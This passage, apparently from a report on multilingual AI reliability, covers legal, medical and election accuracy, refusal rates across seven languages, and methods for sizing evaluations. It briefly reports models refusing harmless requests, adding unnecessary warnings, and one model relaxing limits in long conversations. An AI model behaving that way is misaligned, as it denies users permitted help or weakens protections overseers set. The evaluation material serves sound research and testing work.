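Training on local material looks more promising than general medical training. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Llama model on about 45,000 questions and answers on maternal health and vaccination. On 200 test questions, critical issues halved and clinicians preferred the trained models' answers 78% of the time. The Nigerian organisation HelpMum both made and tested these models, so an independent test would be useful.

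### Law

A model can get the law wrong by inventing a rule, giving an outdated one, or giving a real rule from another jurisdiction. Most tests count all three as the same error.

In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) tested two models on the income limits for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. Each state sets its own limits. Feng asked for the limits for pregnant women, infants and parents in all 50 states and Washington, D.C., and asked each of the 153 questions twice. The models could not search and did little or no reasoning before answering. They gave the right limits for pregnant women and infants 48% to 68% of the time, but the right limit for parents only 21% to 28% of the time.

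This is how the wrong answers that a model gave both times divide up:

| Wrong answer | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The state's own limit from an earlier year | 22 | 16 |
| Another state's current limit | 10 | 25 |
| A standard federal threshold | 8 | 6 |
| A number with no known source | 11 | 15 |

Answers that correctly state the law of another jurisdiction therefore account for a fifth of Claude's repeated errors and two-fifths of GPT's. Every question named the state, so this problem differs from the one Wang and Suresh measured, in which a model picks a country because the user did not name one.

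These counts depend heavily on the method. Each limit has only 30 to 36 different values across the 51 jurisdictions, so a wrong number often matches some other state's by chance. Claude gave 41% of the federal poverty level as the limit for parents in Oklahoma, which is Iowa's current limit but was also Oklahoma's in 2018. Without checking each state's earlier records and other ways of stating the same limit, Feng would have counted 37 and 47 matches instead of 10 and 25. Some of the remaining matches could still be coincidences.

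Language models can be much less accurate about one jurisdiction's law than another's. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three free models which article of a data protection law covers a given matter. They were right 94% to 100% of the time for the European Union's GDPR, but only 7% to 40% of the time for the Saudi equivalent. Asking in Arabic or English made no consistent difference.

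The models' wrong answers did not come from European law. Some questions asked about rights that the GDPR grants and the Saudi law does not. In 15 answers to these questions, the models cited other Saudi articles and never gave the GDPR's article number. When a correct article existed, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of it. Such errors are hard to spot because the cited article exists and belongs to the right law. Usage limits stopped the test at 372 of 720 planned answers, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

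Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossLex*, tested whether models can keep several legal systems apart. They wrote short scenarios, such as a 16-year-old buying an online membership, and worked out the result under Chinese, Californian and German law. Models either answered for one named place or matched three conclusions to the three places. The last column scores the legal sources that they cited when answering for one place. All scores are percentages:

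| Model | One named place | All three matched correctly | Citations (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 86.9 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 71.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 43.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 40.5 | 46.1 |

The figures in the first column make the models look more reliable than they are, because Yang and colleagues kept only questions on which three models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had agreed on the answer and cited acceptable sources.

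The second column is puzzling given the same filter, because the successors of those two models fail most of the matching questions. GPT-5.6 was right about each single place 47% to 51% of the time, hardly more often than about all three together. If it were mixing up two countries, it would usually get the third one right. Answers in the wrong format may explain part of its low score. The citation scores are easier to interpret and show that a model can reach the right conclusion but cite the wrong statute.

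### Elections

Voting rules in the United States differ between states and change often, and many voters would rather read about them in Spanish. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models with web search 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 responses. Fifteen of the questions were ordinary, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", and five contained a false or misleading claim. A language model first flagged possible errors in the answers to the ordinary questions, and seven analysts then coded those answers against official sources.

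These are the percentages of ordinary questions that each model answered accurately and completely. Some of the Spanish figures come from subtracting the reported drop:

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 | under 64 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64 | 40 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61 | 38 |
| All six | 71 | 55 |

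The decline is 16 percentage points (14 in one passage of the study), or more than a fifth of the English score. The study's summary incorrectly gives it as 16 percent. It applies only to the ordinary questions, where the share of answers with something wrong or missing rose from 29% to 45%.

Omissions account for about 64% of the decline. The Spanish answers often had the main fact right but left out a deadline or an exception. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers also rose from 12% to 18%. Literal translation also contributed by making terms such as "polling place" and "county election office" less clear.

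The language gap nearly vanished on the misleading claims, which the models rejected in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. De la Fuente and colleagues attributed the high rate to the wide press coverage and fact-checking of past fraud claims.

The exact figures call for some caution because the researchers asked each question once, reached five of the six models through developer interfaces rather than the apps voters use, and picked states with recent changes or disputes. The models would probably answer more accurately about a typical state.

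A later test found an error rate similar to the English one. In October, 13.9% of seven chatbots' answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes an NPR report. An earlier test also found a Spanish gap. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reported that most models did worse in Spanish on questions about the 2024 election, though Gemini's accuracy rates in the two languages were fairly close.

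### Programming

Language models are unevenly reliable across programming languages, as they are across human ones. They are very good at Python and JavaScript and much weaker at Fortran and Julia, even though whole fields of science depend on Fortran and Julia, according to *Agnostics* (2025). FORM, a language that physicists use for long algebraic calculations, is an extreme case. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that without the documentation, no model it tested, including one with 756 billion parameters, wrote a valid program on its main test.

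Programming differs from the other subjects because a computer can run the answer to check whether it works. Developers can therefore train a model by rewarding it for every program that passes, without a large collection of human examples. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) calls training on automatically checkable results the dominant recipe for post-training. *Agnostics* describes a version that works for nearly any programming language, because the checking program stays the same across languages.

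Practice can make up for scarce text only if the model sometimes succeeds. A common method has the model try each problem several times and compares the attempts, so it learns nothing when all of them fail or all of them pass. If the model passes with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts include both a pass and a failure is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, this is 99% for a model that passes half the time, 57% for one that passes 10% of the time, and 8% for one that passes 1% of the time. It would be zero for FORM without documentation. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) describes the same obstacle in little-used programming languages, where a base model makes so many syntax errors that it rarely gets a reward.

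A model needs some text in a rare programming language before it can benefit from practice, but it doesn't need much, and the text doesn't have to be original. The FORM study cites earlier work in which researchers significantly improved performance by translating training examples from common programming languages into rare ones. Once a model has this text, practice can probably replace much of what is missing.

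This method mostly doesn't work for medicine, law or elections. A program can check a date or the number of a legal article, but not whether a Tamil answer about a sick child leaves out something important. Rare programming languages such as Julia are also easier for models because their rules are the same in every country.

### What search and local documents can fix

The four subjects differ in what a model would find if it looked:

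| Subject | Is there a current, reliable source? | Can a program check the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Usually, in the manual | Yes, as far as the tests go |
| Law | Usually, but changes may be in separate texts | Citations, but not the reasoning |
| Elections | Usually, but old pages stay online | Dates and addresses, but not omissions |
| Medicine | For general facts; often not for local products and services | Rarely |

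Documents help models most when one complete text answers the question, as a programming manual does. They also seem to help models answer voters' questions. In the election study, only a third of the answers that cited no source were complete, and fewer than one in ten were complete in Spanish. The models probably had not searched before giving these answers. Among answers to the misleading claims, one in six Spanish answers had no linked source, compared with about 3% of English ones. Some of the Spanish gap may therefore come from models searching less often in Spanish, which a developer could fix without any new Spanish text.

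A model given the relevant law can still cite it incorrectly. When Yang and colleagues supplied models with passages from the legal texts, scores that required both a right answer and right citations rose only a little. For the Saudi law, Alrajeh suggests looking up every cited article in the official text before showing the citation to the user, which would have caught nearly all the invented citations. That text must also record which articles no longer apply and which deadlines are only in the regulations. In two of four answers, the models described the contents of a repealed article.

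Other errors persist because the current rule is hard to find. Arizona voters had five calendar days after the 2026 election to correct a mismatched signature on a mail ballot, but every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days. No model got more than 70% of the Arizona answers fully right, and de la Fuente and colleagues take the models' similar scores as a sign that good sources were missing. Improving those answers would mainly require better web pages. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, so the information was available but the weaker models failed to use it, and a better model would help.

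Elections are also a favourable case, because officials, charities and journalists all write about them. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that less visible public services get far less coverage. Coverage of medicine in a small language is even worse. A search in Tamil may turn up only a badly translated page, which a model may give more weight to because it is in Tamil. A search also cannot identify which bottle the parent in Salem is holding.

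## Confidence, refusals and values that change with the language

A chatbot that can't tell which bottle a parent is holding should ask, or at least say it is unsure. Models learn to do this mainly in post-training, where they also learn when to refuse a request, when to search the web and how bluntly to criticise. These habits can be weak in a language the model otherwise handles well, because post-training uses far less material than pretraining and much of it is probably in English.

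Examples that teach a model to admit ignorance can be scarce in some languages. If a developer collected 100,000 training examples with the same mix of languages as the public LMSYS-Chat-1M sample and used one in 50 for this purpose, about 1,500 would be in English and three in Arabic. Commercial developers very likely have more Arabic data than this.

Three lessons in Arabic may be enough if the English ones carry over. Many do, because models use some of the same internal features in several languages. But the model has to recognise in Arabic the kind of situation it learned about in English, and then give the response it learned, even if Arabic text usually continues differently. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, raises a similar possibility, that training for consistent values works better in languages with plenty of data. Anthropic has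 not confirmed this.

### Guessing and admitting doubt

A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Whether it should answer at all also depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and "I don't know" scores nothing. A model that is right with probability *p* gains from answering only if

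$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" scores 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. A model that is right 85% of the time in English and 60% of the time in Tamil should then answer in English and output "I don't know" in Tamil. If it learned when to answer from English examples alone, it may answer in both languages, gaining an average of 0.4 points per question in English and losing 0.6 in Tamil.

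This kind of overconfidence is hard for a user to see. Gemini's Hebrew answers varied around the founding year it gave in Hindi, but each one alone would have looked as definite as the Hindi answer. A model could detect this uncertainty by generating several answers and comparing them before replying, though this would take more computation.

Knowing facts and admitting ignorance are also separate skills, and a developer can change one without much changing the other. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards), Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It therefore gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and the two models' net scores are nearly the same.

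Some evidence suggests that Claude expresses doubt more readily in some languages than in others. For its July study, Anthropic placed real conversations on a scale from candour, where Claude is open about its uncertainty, to execution, where it gives a more polished and confident answer. Claude leaned furthest towards candour in Dutch, often by admitting its errors, and furthest towards execution in Indonesian. It also leaned towards candour in English and towards execution in Arabic. Claude's exam scores are slightly lower in Arabic than in English, so a well-calibrated model would express slightly more doubt in Arabic than in English.

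These conversations involved subjective tasks, such as giving advice. They show that a user may see fewer signs of doubt in Indonesian or Arabic, but not that Claude invents more facts in those languages.

### Refusals in seven languages

A refusal can go wrong in two ways, because a model can help with something harmful or turn down something harmless. Anthropic tests both with single messages on 16 sensitive subjects in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It runs each test on the bare model that software developers can rent, and again on the Claude.ai website, where a standing set of instructions (the *system prompt*) precedes every conversation. These are the failure rates, in per cent:

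| Model | Harmful requests: gave harmful help, bare model | Same, on Claude.ai | Harmless requests: refused, bare model | Same, on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Fable 5 | 3.06 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Opus 5 | 3.66 | 1.46 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.54 |

Each figure combines all seven languages, but it still limits how large the differences between them can be. If every language had the same number of requests, and all of Fable 5.1's failures on Claude.ai were in one language, it would have given harmful help with 3.3% of the requests in that language. The same calculation for the bare model gives 37%, so the combined figure alone can't rule out a serious gap between languages for that model. The bare model's refusal rate for harmless requests was zero overall, so it must have been zero in every language.

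Results from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, suggest that an extreme gap between languages is unlikely. *Section 8*, an online summary of that model's system card, reports minimal differences between the same seven languages on harmful requests. Subject mattered far more than language. Mythos Preview failed on more than a quarter of requests about illegal drugs, compared with under 5% for Claude Opus 4.6, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two models' overall scores.

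Requests about drugs are also the main reason the bare Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5. In one case it declined to give an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades strictly and counted many such answers as failures even though they discouraged drug use. Claude Opus 5.5 was released three weeks later. It also scored slightly below Opus 5 on harmful requests, again mainly because of drugs, and rarely refused harmless ones, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

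A company that builds a Hindi health service on the bare model therefore has to write its own instructions to give its users the protection that Claude.ai users receive. Single messages are also the easiest case. Anthropic's reviewers found that in longer conversations, Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

None of the seven languages has as little text as Amharic or Yoruba, and safety training is generally less reliable in low-resource languages.

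### English and Persian answers about a war

A model can also answer a question in both languages but reject a prejudice in only one of them. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 eight questions, each ten times in English and ten times in Persian. ADL's *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports 800 responses, although this design would produce only 640.

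Every model was less willing to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian. These are some of the contrasts:

| Subject of the question | Model | Typical English answer | Typical Persian answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Iran spreads antisemitism | Gemini | Yes, through state policy, media and education | Observers see a sometimes blurred boundary with criticism of Israel |
| Whether Americans are dying for Israel | ChatGPT | Americans have died, but not literally for Israel | There is no definite answer |
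| Whether Donald Trump is a puppet for the Jews | Grok | No credible evidence, and an echo of conspiracy theories | Not in the strictest sense |
| Whether American behaviour is "Jewlike" | Gemini | The word is an antisemitic trope | An analysis of strategy and national interests |

The Persian answers were not uniformly worse. One of Grok's warned that the word "puppet" can be offensive and recall old stereotypes.

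ADL distinguishes a reluctance to call something antisemitic from gaps in knowledge. The Persian word for "Jewlike" is a common derogatory adjective. Persian speakers know it is an insult but rarely write about it, while English text about antisemitism is plentiful and explicit. A model that learned in English to reject slurs may therefore not recognise this one. Native speakers who rate answers for a developer might overlook it too.

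The Persian answers showed gaps in knowledge. Gemini's English answers named the war and mentioned American casualties, but its Persian answers discussed what the United States would probably do if a war broke out. Asked whether Ayatollah Khomeini had been right about Israel, Claude gave a detailed answer in English and a much more general one in Persian that didn't mention the war. ChatGPT included nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian answers.

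ADL does not know why the Persian answers missed current events, but the models probably did not search the web when answering in Persian. The war had begun on 28 February, at most a month before the tests, so the models can hardly have learned about it in training, and the English answers must have drawn on web searches. A search in Persian would surely have found news of a war in Iran too. A failure to search would also fit the missing links, and in the election study Spanish answers came without sources more often than English ones. If so, the problem is a weak tendency to search rather than a lack of Persian text, and a developer could correct it in post-training.

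The comparison of tone is less certain. ADL mostly gives examples instead of counts, and its researchers judged the Persian answers from Gemini's machine translations, only 20 of which a native speaker checked. The questions deliberately included slurs and conspiracy theories, so they don't show how often an ordinary Persian user would get a worse answer. ADL also acknowledges that it judged the answers by a Western understanding of antisemitism. The findings about missing links and talk of a hypothetical war don't depend on that judgement.

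### When the available text takes one side

More Persian text would not necessarily teach a model to object to the word for "Jewlike", because the skew comes from who wrote the text and what they took for granted. If most writers use the word without comment, ten times as much text would contain about ten times as many such uses.

State media can skew a corpus in the same way, and their influence can be greater than their share of all pages suggests. Li and colleagues found that only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb2 came from state media. In a corpus of 10 million pages, that would be 20,000. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of these pages were about government policy, compared with one in 1,000 of the other pages. State media would then supply 5,000 of roughly 15,000 pages on the subject, or a third, and that share would be the same in a larger corpus. The same reasoning applies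 to any subject that state media cover heavily and others rarely mention.

The count also leaves out other Chinese websites, which publish under state censorship. A model could therefore give fluent, detailed answers about Chinese politics that favour the government's account when asked in Chinese, and quite different answers in English. A shortage of text would instead lead to vague or wrong answers on many subjects. Correcting a slant also requires a different remedy, because a developer has to add independent sources or give them more weight, and censorship may have made those sources scarce in the language.

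A model that has learned the English account may not use it when answering in Chinese. Even when given documents with both accounts, the models that Ki and colleagues tested mostly based their answers on the document in the language of the question.

Similar reasoning may apply to Gemini's answers about whether Iran spreads antisemitism, because the Iranian state controls many Persian news outlets. But ADL compared answers without examining training text, and Li and colleagues counted pages but did not compare answers in two languages, so neither study can show how much of a difference between answers comes from state media.

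### Which companies a model recommends

The language of a question also affects commercial advice. In *The Language Blind Spot*, Żatuchin (2026) studied what three models with web search (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Perplexity Sonar Pro) wrote about 66 brands. The brands came from 11 countries in northern and central Europe and included multinationals such as IKEA and local companies such as Lietuvos paštas, the Lithuanian post office. Żatuchin asked 15 questions about each brand in 12 languages and collected 35,640 answers.

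Some of the questions asked for the leading companies in an industry and country. When the question was in the brand's home language instead of English, the share of answers that named a local company rose by 80 percentage points on average, while the share that named a multinational rose by 15 points. Someone in Vilnius who asks in English may therefore hear about IKEA but not about a Lithuanian competitor.

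An increase of 80 points is surprisingly large, since the English questions named the country too. The method may have exaggerated it, because the measure counts answers that name the brand, and an English answer might well say "Lithuania Post" instead of "Lietuvos paštas". Unless the count allowed for both names, it would miss some of the English recommendations. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which has its own index of how brands appear in AI answers, so the company may benefit from the conclusion that businesses should check AI answers in other languages besides English.

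The models' tone varied less between languages than their choice of companies did. On a scale from −1 to +1, English answers were the most critical, at −0.147, followed by German at −0.060. Estonian (+0.140) and Lithuanian (+0.094) were the most positive. If less text in a language simply meant worse treatment, the smaller languages would have had the more negative scores. Żatuchin suggests that larger languages have more critical journalism for a model to find, while smaller ones have more neutral or promotional text, which would be another bias caused by the sources. But the program that scored the tone tends to rate long, list-like answers as negative, and the typical English answer had 289 words compared with 189 in Finnish, so some of the apparent criticism in English may only reflect the length of the answers.

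Shared news sources may matter as much as kinship between languages. When Żatuchin grouped the languages by how similar the answers were, Estonian clustered with Latvian and Lithuanian, to which it is unrelated, and Finnish with Swedish, English and German. Business news in Finland relies heavily on English and Swedish sources, which would explain the Finnish grouping.

### Warmth and rigour in 20 languages

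The largest study of how a chatbot's manner varies with language is Anthropic's from July 2026. It covers 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which users asked for something subjective. The sample is split evenly across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the site's 20 most common languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

Researchers at the company started from 3,307 values that they had found in Claude's responses in earlier work, such as encouragement and accuracy, and merged those with similar meanings into 339. Claude then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. A statistical method looked for values that tend to appear together and reduced them to four scales, or axes. These are the languages in which Claude leaned furthest towards each end:

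| Axis | Furthest towards the first end | Furthest towards the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude's responses varied most between languages in their balance of warmth and rigour, and of candour and execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more polite and playful and more often affirmed users' ideas and work. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence.

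People may ask for different things in different languages, so Anthropic controlled for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed. The four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after these controls, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Most of the variation along the axes is between individual conversations rather than between languages, so language accounts for only part of that 15%.

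For scale, the largest shift for any model on any axis was Opus 4.7's lean towards caution, at 0.24 standard deviations. If the conversations follow a bell curve, about 59% of Opus 4.7's are more cautious than the overall average, compared with 50% with no shift. A user would hardly notice this in a single conversation, but it adds up over thousands. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth by 0.17 and Opus 4.6 towards rigour by 0.10. A user can choose a warmer model but is much less likely to choose a language for how the model behaves in it.

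The labels are the weakest part of the study. Sonnet 4.6 assigned them, so one of the three models under study labelled its own conversations as well as those of the other two. If it labels ordinary Hindi courtesy as warmth, some of the difference between languages comes from the labelling. Anthropic checked for this by having 800 conversations translated into eight languages and comparing the labels, but The Decoder reports that the company could not rule out some remaining bias. The controls are also imperfect, because Hindi and Russian users may differ in age or profession, and Claude may be responding to signs of that in their messages.

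Anthropic does not yet know which properties of its training data cause the differences. One possibility is the amount of text in each language. Another is the kind of text, since Claude may express different values in a language where professional writing is over-represented than in one where most of the text is casual. If amount were the main cause, Claude should behave similarly in languages with similar amounts of text, and differ more from how it behaves in English in languages with less text. Claude is similarly rigorous in Russian and English even though there is far less Russian text, which is weak evidence against amount being the only explanation.

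### Good manners or unequal service

Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask Claude for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and who may get different impressions of how good it is. Anthropic has not decided whether this is a fault. Claude may be following the different conversational norms of each language, or it may behave as intended in some languages and fall short in others.

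ADL takes a firmer position. It accepts that people can reasonably disagree about where a cultural norm ends and a harmful trope begins, but wants models to be equally accurate, current and well sourced in every language. In Israel National News' *AI chatbots consistently fail to identify, reject antisemitism in Persian* (2026), ADL's Daniel Kelley compares an English answer that calls antisemitism state policy with a Persian one about blurred boundaries and says "those are not the same product". The professionals whom Bui and colleagues surveyed also disagreed with one another.

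Separating tone from content resolves much of this disagreement. Suppose the business plan would run out of money in six months. A Hindi answer can politely praise the idea first and then explain the shortfall gently, but if it omits the shortfall or makes it sound minor, Hindi speakers receive unequal service. Anthropic's axes can't fully separate tone from content because they record which values an answer expresses, not whether it mentions every serious problem. But challenging assumptions, correcting details and asking for evidence are matters of content, so if Claude does these less often in Hindi for equally flawed plans, politeness is not a sufficient excuse.

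However, English should not be the standard in every respect. Claude is most cautious in English, and some of its warnings may be unnecessary. If so, Arabic speakers are better served because they see fewer of them. A model that names more local companies when asked in Lithuanian is probably also giving most of those users a better answer than the English one.

Claude's *constitution*, the document in which Anthropic describes how the model should behave, calls for warmth, caution and honesty but does not specify how they should vary between languages. Anthropic proposes asking users how much they trust Claude and how well their decisions turn out, and giving weight to the views of each language's speakers. Speakers of the same language will not all want the same style of answer. A founder in Delhi who is about to borrow money may prefer the bluntness that Claude shows in Russian. Claude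 could be as blunt in Hindi if asked, but the founder would first have to know that the Hindi answer was gentler.

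## How developers can test for the gaps

A developer can ask a model the same question in 20 languages and compare the answers, while a user typically sees one answer in one language. It is harder to choose which of thousands of possible user contexts to test and how many questions to ask in each.

### The procedure

A developer can work through six steps:

1. List the user contexts the product will serve. Usage logs show the languages, account settings often show the country, and a classifier can sort past conversations by domain. Dialects, mixed languages and Hindi typed in Latin letters need separate entries if many people write that way.
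2. Rank the contexts by the number of users and the harm that a wrong answer would do.
3. Choose existing questions for each context, or have people write new ones.
4. Run the questions on the product that people will use, with the same model size, instructions and search tools.
5. Score the answers separately for each context, and have native speakers check a sample.
6. Repeat the test after every change to the model or the product.

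Ranking the gaps requires a judgement about harm. Suppose a chatbot receives 500,000 questions a month about films in Hindi and 20,000 about medicine in Tamil. If a wrong medical answer does 100 times as much harm as a wrong answer about a film, medicine in Tamil should come first, because its total, weighted by harm, is four times as high. Usage logs probably undercount the people a model serves worst, since many of them will have stopped using it, so a developer should also look at how many people speak each language.

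This ranking doesn't suit tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker can use whichever language gets past the refusals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends covering more languages in such tests. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. A harmful answer in Swahili may come from the model or from a failure of the separate program that screens messages, which need different fixes.

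Developers need to retest a model even after small changes. Compressing Tiny Aya, for example, tended to reduce quality most in languages with little text on the web. Reusing the same questions lets developers compare the old and new versions directly, but questions can leak into training data over time. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if the English original of a test leaks, its translations can be contaminated too. Developers therefore need to keep test questions private and replace some regularly.

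### How many questions each context needs

Suppose a model answers 90% of medical questions correctly in English and 85% in Tamil. If a developer tests it on only 50 questions in each language, the Tamil score will match or exceed the English one about a quarter of the time by chance.

Researchers usually aim for 80% *power*, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. They also usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, calculates the number of questions with a standard approximation. For two separate sets of questions it is

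$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of questions in each context, and the two values of *p* are the accuracies. The number 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. For accuracies of 90% and 85%, the fraction is 87 and *n* is about 680. A developer testing 20 language-and-locale pairs in each of five domains has 100 contexts and needs about 68,000 questions.

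The total depends heavily on the size of the gap that the developer wants to detect:

| Accuracy in the reference context | Accuracy in the other context | Questions per context | Questions for 100 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 60 | 6,000 |
| 90% | 80% | 200 | 20,000 |
| 90% | 85% | 680 | 68,000 |
| 90% | 88% | 3,800 | 380,000 |

With 100 contexts, some results will also be false alarms. Even if no gaps existed, about five contexts would differ significantly from the reference at the 5% level. *evalci* can correct for this with Holm's procedure, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. With 100 comparisons, its strictest step lowers the 5% level to 0.05%, which raises *n* from 680 to about 1,600. Retesting the suspicious contexts with new questions usually takes less work.

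### Ways to need fewer questions

Asking the same questions in both languages saves the most for the least trouble. A question that the model gets right in both languages, or wrong in both, says nothing about the gap, so only the remaining questions matter. If *b* is the share that the model gets right only in English and *c* the share it gets right only in Tamil, then

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

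With *b* at 8% and *c* at 3%, the gap is still 5 points, but 340 questions are enough. Developers can translate the same 340 into all 20 languages, so five domains need only 1,700 original questions plus their translations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of paired analysis for comparing two models on one test, and the same mathematics applies to comparing one model in two languages. Pairing works only if a question has the same answer everywhere, so developers still need separate questions about local brands or voting rules.

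Translated questions add much less precision to an average over all languages than new questions do. One school mathematics test has 250 problems, each in ten languages. For an Anthropic model, Miller calculated a standard error (a measure of how far a score may be off by chance) of 1.62 points for the overall average. Treating the 2,500 versions as unrelated questions would have given 0.86. The 2,500 versions therefore gave about as much precision as 700 separate questions.

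Sampling several answers to each question also lets a test detect smaller differences between models. In an example Miller works through, a test of 198 questions can detect a difference of 13.2 points between two models if each model answers once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. These figures rest on invented but plausible assumptions about how difficulty varies. The benefit shrinks after a few answers per question, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which questions happen to be in the test. Making the model's answers less random instead would mean testing a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

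A *pooled* statistical model analyses all contexts together. It estimates an effect for each language, an effect for each domain, and an adjustment for each combination. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses this kind of model to compare several AI models on the same questions, and shows that paired tests are a special case of it. The same approach could compare languages instead of AI models. If Tamil lags by about the same amount in every domain, 680 Tamil questions spread over the five domains would be enough to detect the gap. For 20 languages, that would be 13,600 questions instead of 68,000.

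The drawback of a pooled model is that it pulls estimates for unusual contexts towards the average. Suppose a chatbot gets 70% of 50 Odia law questions right but averages 85% in Odia, and domains within a language typically differ by about 4 points. The pooled estimate for Odia law would be about 79%. That is sensible if the low score was bad luck, but if the true figure is 70%, pooling has hidden more than half of the 15-point gap. High-risk contexts therefore need enough questions to give a reliable estimate without pooling.

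Ranking contexts by risk is simpler. A developer could use 680 questions in each of the 15 contexts where errors matter most, 200 in each of the next 35 and 60 in each of the last 50. The total is 20,200 questions, less than a third of the 68,000 needed to use 680 in every context. The developer would probably miss a gap of 5 points in a low-risk context but notice one of 20 points. The Frontier Model Forum suggests three similar tiers, with full testing for a few priority languages, basic testing for others and a minimum safety standard for languages with few resources.

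### Translated, locally written and real-user questions

A larger sample can't make up for questions that test the wrong thing. The three main sources of questions have different strengths:

| Source | What it detects best | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Loss of accuracy from the language alone | Translators and checkers for each language | Bad or unnatural wording; facts from another country |
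| Local writers | Missing knowledge of a place | Local experts' time | Difficulty differs between places; writers' own blind spots |
| Real users | Trouble with what people actually ask | Privacy safeguards, and experts to write or rate answers | Misses people who don't use the product; often has no agreed answer |

Even a well-translated prompt can fail to test what it was meant to test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of language models by government AI safety institutes. One prompt checked whether a model would help violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute rated the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so the prompt could not test this. The Cantonese translations also needed heavy editing because the translation program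 kept mixing in Mandarin.

Tests translated from English also miss questions that were not in the original. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* that a translated health test may not cover what Indian users need to know about tuberculosis, which is common in India and rare in much of the West. They cite Samiksha as a better approach. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed this set of tests with Indian community health workers, who contributed the words people use and their preferences for answer length.

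Only questions from real users are sure to contain the omissions and spelling mistakes that those users make. A parent in Salem may write only "how much for a one year old", without naming the drug or its strength, while a test writer would probably include both. An incomplete question like this has no single right answer, so an expert has to decide which questions or warnings a good reply would include.

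To test a model on medicine in Tamil, a developer could combine all three: 340 translated questions about general medical facts, 200 from doctors in Tamil Nadu about local products and services, and perhaps 100 real questions for experts to rate. If the model does well on the first set but badly on the second, adding general Tamil text to the training data is unlikely to help.

### Which measures to report

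A single average can't represent these results. The scores below are invented, in per cent correct:

| Model | English | Hindi | Tamil | Average | Error ratio, Tamil to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 93 | 84 | 91 | 4.0 |
| B | 90 | 88 | 86 | 88 | 1.4 |
| C | 80 | 79 | 78 | 79 | 1.1 |

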